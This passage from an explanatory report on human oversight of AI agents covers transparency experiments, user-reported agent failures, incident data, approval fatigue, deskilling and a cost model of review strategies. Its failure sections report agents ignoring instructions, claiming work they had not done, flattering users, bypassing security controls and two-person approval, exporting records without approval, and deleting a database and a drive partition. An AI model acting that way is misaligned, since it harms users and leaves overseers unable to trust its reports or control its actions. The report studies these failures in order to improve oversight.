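| 3: What it expects | Predicted results, chance of success and uncertainty | "The files will be in the repository, ready to add." |

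A supervisor could notice that the current folder doesn't match the expected result, but only if the display reads the folder from the computer. If the display relied on the agent's own account, all three levels would match but be wrong.

### Experiments with operators of unmanned vehicles

Most of the evidence on live transparency comes from simulated military tasks. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed several unmanned vehicles, and an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for each mission. Everyone completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency: the basic plan, the plan with the agent's reasoning, and the plan with the agent's reasoning, predictions and uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, outside information such as the commander's intent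 made the agent's recommendation wrong.

People performed best at the highest level of transparency, where they were better at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Their workload and response time did not increase. When Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a slightly different display, more transparency again improved performance without adding workload, but people took longer to respond. That delay would matter to someone trying to stop an agent, though it may not matter to someone choosing a plan.

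Another experiment divided people's attention more realistically. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for their squad. When the display showed all three SAT levels, they understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its next state better than when it showed only the first two, and their workload was no higher. The differences were modest: the display accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in comprehension. Adding the robot's uncertainty brought no further benefit.

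More information can also do harm. In a study of a convoy-planning agent called RoboLeader, people tended to accept its route changes too readily when it gave no reason. A short reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", reduced this complacency and improved their choices. Adding the age of the information ("1 hour") removed the benefit, possibly because people did not know how to interpret an hour-old report of fog. In a second experiment, where participants could see information about both routes, reasons seemed to help nobody much and to hurt people prone to complacency.

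van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed this literature systematically. They began with 1,714 records and ended with 17 experiments, 53% of them military and 47% based on the SAT model. Overall, transparency seemed to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it actively. They did not extend this conclusion to people who only monitored an agent, which is how many users spend a long run. Results also varied with the task, the agent and how well the display integrated the information.

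Later experiments had mostly similar results. The review became part of a dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, which also tested displays for self-steering ships on 34 navigators. Transparency affected their situation awareness and performance but not their mental workload. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, high transparency even reduced workload and decision time compared with medium transparency, probably because the researchers used icons and graphics instead of text.

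That study also found that high transparency helped people accept good advice but not reject bad advice. The combined interface in the previous section had the same weakness. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that additional information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation, although people seemed to examine the information more closely without one. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that transparency made people's use of automation more accurate, but telling them how confident the automation was did not.

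These results may not carry over fully to software agents. Operators in the vehicle experiments chose between a few options on a display that researchers had designed for the task. A coding agent can take hundreds of different actions, and its written reasoning may omit what caused them.

### Failures that users report

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for failures in how an agent handled a task, leaving out cases where it lacked the ability to do it. A language model identified 6,623 reports of failure in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories. On a sample that people had labelled, about 95% of the model's labels were right, but it missed about a third of the failures.

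The most common complaint was that an agent kept running without making progress (15.4% of reports). The next most common were that it ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%), departed from the agreed plan (11.5%) or reported work it had not done (10.3%). One user complained that supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the work alone.

Reddit posts are a poor guide to how often failures happen, because people post about what annoys or surprises them. So Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read scenarios for five of the categories and said whether they had experienced anything similar.

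| Failure | Share of Reddit reports | Survey participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in to the user despite contrary evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Excessive flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

The two measures were unrelated across all 23 categories. People's unaided memories were no better, since nobody mentioned flattery when the researchers first asked participants to recall a failure.

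Participants tended to rate the most serious categories of failure, such as bypassing a security control, as the hardest to notice (a correlation of −0.61). A supervisor who watches a running agent for visible trouble will therefore mostly see the less serious kinds. However, participants only judged how noticeable a failure would be, and nobody tested whether they would notice it. The low counts at the bottom of the table may also be misleading, because people can't report a leak they never discovered.

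### What people could see, stop and undo

Wang and colleagues studied more harmful failures, collecting 695 incidents from two public databases and identifying 12 kinds of breakdown between people and AI systems. They also divided the incidents by autonomy. In low-autonomy incidents (453), such as most conversations with a chatbot, the user took part at every step. In high-autonomy incidents (242), the agent led and the user delegated, approved or observed. The percentages below are calculated from these counts. One incident can involve several kinds of breakdown.

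| Breakdown | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| People could not see what the agent was doing | 4% | 8% |
| People could not easily pause, redirect or constrain it | 10% | 15% |
| Nobody noticed the error before it spread | 25% | 16% |
| The failure was visible, but too late to prevent it | 1% | 22% |
| An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person failed | 6% | 7% |
| Nobody could undo or properly correct the result | 5% | 8% |

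In the fourth row, 54 of the 60 incidents in which people saw the failure too late to prevent it involved high autonomy. Wang and colleagues don't draw conclusions from differences in their counts, because the databases contain only publicly reported failures and the two groups include very different products. Still, the pattern is what you would expect when an agent can finish a harmful action before anyone can respond.

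Approval steps didn't always protect people either. An agent at a financial services firm exported 45,000 customer records without needing approval, and the system logged the export only after the data had left. At Amazon, a coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated permissions and so bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes. The agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

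Some agents also harmed people who weren't supervising them. While testing a booking system, one agent removed another member from a waiting list and then could not restore their place. An explanation to the agent's user could have helped that member only if it had come before the removal.

### Repeated approvals and lost practice

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more a system can do, the less its operators practise and the less they know about its current state, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

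Their argument has two main parts. The first is approval fatigue, in which users who keep getting harmless permission requests stop reading them and click "approve" out of habit. The second is that people who hand over their work get less practice at it and gradually lose the knowledge they need to recognise a mistake.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the effect could reinforce itself. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next version will be harder to supervise. They predict this last step but don't present measurements of it.

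The evidence on attention is mixed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users let agents act without approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted them more often. Approval fatigue alone would explain the first finding but not the second. Experienced users may have learned to save their attention for important moments. To test this, researchers would need to compare the interruptions with the errors that occurred. Reddit users complained more than three times as often about agents failing to ask before a consequential action as about agents asking unnecessarily.

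Long uneventful use can still wear down attention badly. Wang and colleagues' collection of incidents includes a fatal crash in which a Tesla driver had used Autopilot regularly for months. During the 37 minutes it was engaged on the last trip, the driver's hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. This single case shows that a person can disregard repeated, unambiguous alerts, though not how common that is.

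Some of the most direct measurements of lost skill come from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it (summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*). In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after they used AI.

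| Examinations in which doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish study counted adenomas, which can develop into cancer, while the Norwegian one counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so the two countries' rates are not directly comparable. The changes are still informative. The Polish doctors' odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 31%. The Norwegian trial found no significant loss in either group and no lasting gain for the inexperienced doctors. The inexperienced doctors' overall rate was higher in the last phase than in the first, but several of them with low detection rates performed few examinations in that phase, which raised the group's average. After the researchers accounted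 for differences between doctors and patients, the odds of finding a polyp were almost unchanged.

The Norwegian results are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but they are consistent with a smaller one. Neither study had a control group that never used AI, so changes in patients or working habits could have affected the results of both. Together, the studies show that loss of skill is possible but not inevitable.

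They may also underestimate the risk for people who supervise agents. A doctor using AI still performs the whole examination, whereas a programmer whose agent writes all the code may stop programming. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI for this reason, along with breaks and moving people between tasks.

### Where to spend the supervisor's attention

An agent that explains every action hides nothing, but its supervisor has to find the one explanation that matters among hundreds that don't. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 newcomers use two commercial agents for simple tasks such as planning a holiday. They found that the amount the agents wrote was one of five main obstacles.

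An agent could instead explain itself only on request. This suits experts, who can skip what they already know, and it avoids interruptions. But people have to suspect a problem before they ask about it. In the website run, most supervisors would have had no reason to ask about a command that printed nothing.

Software could also alert the supervisor when the agent departs from its plan. This would address one of the most common complaints in the Reddit data, and Mittal and colleagues similarly suggest organising a live display around the user's goals rather than listing events in order. But many alerts would flag harmless changes, because agents often have good reasons to change a plan. The coding agents discussed earlier abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps on average. The software would also give no warning when an agent followed a bad plan.

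The last option is to review only actions that could do serious harm or can't be undone. Microsoft has proposed something similar, with agents referring only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. People would then review an action before it does harm, which is the only time review could have saved the database. But someone has to know which actions need approval. The agent that deleted the database used an access token that its owners had issued for managing web domains. They hadn't realised that the token also allowed deletion. Another agent destroyed a drive partition while clearing a project's cache, because its command bypassed the recycle bin. A list of actions that need approval will always have gaps, so permissions should limit what the agent can do.

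### A worked example

Suppose one person supervises several agents that take 1,000 actions a week. Ten of these are serious errors. Two are irreversible and lose 600 minutes each, and eight are reversible and take 30 minutes each to repair later. With no supervision, the total time lost is 2 × 600 + 8 × 30 = 1,440 minutes a week.

Of the agent's 1,000 actions, 40 are irreversible, including the only two errors. Each review takes a minute, while the agent waits. An attentive supervisor recognises 80% of the errors they review, but one who has to approve all 1,000 actions recognises only 40%. A program that detects departures from the plan flags 70% of errors and 5% of sound actions. A supervisor who asks for explanations chooses 50 actions and does no better than chance at picking out the errors.

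| Approach | Reviews | Loss prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain and approve every action | 1,000 | 576 min | −424 min |
| Explain on request | 50 | 58 min | 8 min |
| Alert on departures from the plan | 57 | 806 min | 750 min |
| Review irreversible actions | 40 | 960 min | 920 min |
| Review irreversible actions and alert on the rest | 93 | 1,094 min | 1,001 min |

Approving every action takes more time than it saves. Even if the supervisor's attention never lapsed, the net saving would be only 152 minutes. Reviewing irreversible actions works well because it directs the supervisor's attention to the two errors that account for most of the loss.

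The table doesn't show that supervisors have more reason to ignore the alerts as agents become more reliable. The program flags 7 real errors and about 50 sound actions, so only one alert in eight is real. If the agents made half as many errors, the number of false alarms would hardly change, and only about one alert in fifteen would be real. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a broader form of this problem, in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information as automation improves.

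Combining the last two approaches looks best, but the additional 53 alerts save 81 minutes only if the supervisor stays as attentive as before. If the extra interruptions reduced the share of errors the supervisor recognises from 80% to 70%, the net saving would fall to 864 minutes, less than reviewing the irreversible actions alone would save. The combination breaks even with that approach at a recognition rate of about 74%.

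A team could estimate that share by planting known errors among the actions it sends for review, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and giving people a break or more training when they miss them. But the team would need several hundred planted errors to reliably distinguish 80% from 74%. With only a handful each week, it could detect that a supervisor had stopped reading, but not that the extra alerts had begun to do more harm than good.
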